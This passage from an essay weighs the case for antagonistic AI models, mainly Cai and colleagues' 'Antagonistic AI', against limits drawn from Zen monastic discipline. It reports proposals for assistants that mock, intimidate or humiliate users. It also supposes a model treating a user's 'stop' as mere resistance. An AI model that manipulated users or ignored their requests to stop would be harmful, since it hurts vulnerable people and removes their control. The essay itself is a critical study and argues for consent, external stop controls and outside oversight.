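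Subtracting hostility from the score also allows insults when their gain is large enough. Under the light penalty, an insult with a gain of 0.36 would score 0.30 and beat the plain challenge. The developer could instead reject every reply above a fixed level of hostility, whatever its gain, much as Dōgen allowed a teacher to scold but never to use foul language. This would give up any benefit that only an insult could bring. A developer unwilling to lose that benefit accepts harshness when the expected benefit is large enough, and users then depend on the accuracy of the estimate.

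### The case for an antagonistic assistant

Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, make the strongest case for allowing some harshness. They want designers to explore systems that are rude, dismissive or confrontational when this benefits the user. They argue that polite assistants aren't neutral, because companies choose the values that raters reward, and that the resulting assistants treat adults as too fragile to hear anything unpleasant. Yet people seek out unpleasant experiences for good reasons. They face their fears in exposure therapy, act out painful scenes in psychodrama, and appoint devil's advocates to attack their plans. If someone asks a machine to criticize his business idea harshly, refusing him for his own good is also paternalistic.

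They suggest that antagonism could build resilience, relieve pent-up feelings, entertain people, strengthen their ideas, help them change and reflect on themselves, and bring them closer to others who have been through the same thing. They tried antagonistic programs themselves, and one of them kept using a program for work because its harsh criticism of every idea was so useful. Another described a personal difficulty to a program, which replied dismissively that there were better things to do. This author then put down the phone and did something else. Ordinary GPT-4 gave sympathy and a list of suggestions, which prolonged the conversation without easing the distress. But a model also told one of them that giving up smoking was a stupid idea.

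Cai and colleagues then asked 17 people to invent antagonistic systems in a two-hour workshop. One team designed an assistant that would let young LGBTQ+ people rehearse coming out to someone hostile. This is probably the paper's best example of useful harshness, because the user will meet the hostility anyway and the program is only playing a part. Its use doesn't depend on claiming that the user deserves the abuse or that the abuse reflects deep insight into their condition, as defenders of Huangbo claim about his blows to students. A developer could try this with written instructions instead of retraining the model, which would avoid one way the hostility could spread.

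Other proposals depend much more on the machine's judgement. One would mock people about to overspend on takeaway food, and another would criticise their clothes and posture through smart glasses to help them seem richer. The paper also lists manipulation, intimidation and humiliation as possible techniques. Many of the claimed benefits do not require such treatment. For example, a program can find the weak point in a business plan without commenting on the owner's character.

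The paper was itself a small test of the idea, because its authors asked GPT-4 to criticise their draft as antagonistically as possible. The resulting criticism was that they took too little interest in ethics and had no empirical evidence of benefits. This was partly correct, since they acknowledge that they have no rigorous evidence that antagonistic systems work. They felt defensive at first and then revised the paper. The criticism was useful, but they had asked for it, it was about a text, and they could judge whether it was right.

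The proposed safeguards are fairly strict. Users must opt in after a thorough briefing, and they must be able to control how antagonistic the system is and trigger an emergency stop at any time. The system should check that they are in a fit state, explain why it behaves as it does, and offer to talk through any distress afterwards. Designers should try it on themselves first. The system should also stay within what the user has agreed to, so someone who asks for harsh criticism of his ideas should not face attacks on his identity.

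### Where consent runs out

A user may turn on a harsh mode when he feels confident and return to it when he is in crisis. Cai and colleagues recognise that the same treatment can help a person one day and not the next, and they recommend asking him about his state as well as estimating it. But someone in crisis may say he is fine, or even want cruelty because he believes he deserves it. Among offenders, confrontational therapy seems to have harmed those with low self-esteem, and such people may find it hardest to press the stop button. A harsh mode should therefore end as soon as a user shows signs of crisis, even if he wants to go on. This is paternalistic too, but a user who is wrongly interrupted loses only some harsh treatment.

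Consent is also a problem for any method that depends on surprise, as Linji's blows apparently did. Telling users enough for them to agree to what happens would remove the shock. Methods that still work after they've been explained are easier to defend. Physics students could know in advance that active learning would feel confusing, and a writer who asks for severe comments on a chapter knows roughly what he'll get.

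The charge of paternalism also applies to antagonistic systems. A program that interrupts someone's dinner order imposes a judgment about what counts as a poor decision. People at the workshop asked at what point stopping bad behaviour would also stop people from enjoying life, and Cai and colleagues admit that choosing the right goal is difficult. It helps if the user chooses the goal and can change it. The user can then reasonably complain that the harshness didn't serve that goal, and the developer can't defend it by claiming that the user had a deeper need.

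A widely used assistant can repeat the same misjudgement with many people, whereas a teacher who misjudges a student hurts that one student. If 10 million people used a harsh mode once a week and it badly misjudged one conversation in a thousand, it would mistreat 10,000 people a week. Those people might well have something in common, such as a way of writing that the model classified as arrogance. Scale would also help the company test the mode, by randomly giving some willing users a plain version and comparing the results. But the company would have to want to know the answer, and harsh modes might be popular as entertainment whether or not they helped.

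### Which monastic limits would work in software

Requiring consent is the easiest limit to copy. An assistant could wait for a request each time, as some monitors do before using the stick, instead of relying on a setting the user chose last month. But a user who ticks a box knows much less about what they are agreeing to than an applicant who has spent days at the gate of a Rinzai monastery. A user would learn more from a trial session in the harsh mode than from a paragraph of warnings.

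Software can stop more reliably than a human monitor, as long as the model doesn't decide whether to stop. A model that has learned to treat objections as resistance might treat "stop" as one more objection. A separate program should therefore control the stop button and end the harsh mode without input from the model, and users should not have to give a reason. Users can already end a conversation by closing the window, but someone who relies on the assistant for his job can't always stop using it.

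A user can also keep a copy of every word, which gives him better evidence than a student who was alone with Sasaki in the interview room, but he still has to find someone to read it. If complaints go only to the company, the company judges its own product, much as the Zen Studies Society judged Shimano for decades. A company that believes discomfort can help users can also take an angry message as a sign that the method is working, as counsellors once did with angry clients. It could guard against this by deciding in advance how many complaints would end the experiment and by letting an outside body see them all.

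Other limits have no real counterpart for AI assistants. Dōgen forbade teachers to feel hatred, but a developer can check only an assistant's words and their effects. An assistant can produce an apology as moving as Rujing's, but the assistant loses nothing by making it, and the user has no reason to expect better treatment tomorrow. A user alone with a harsh assistant at night also lacks the companions a monk could turn to, so the developer should give him someone to contact who can turn the harsh mode off.
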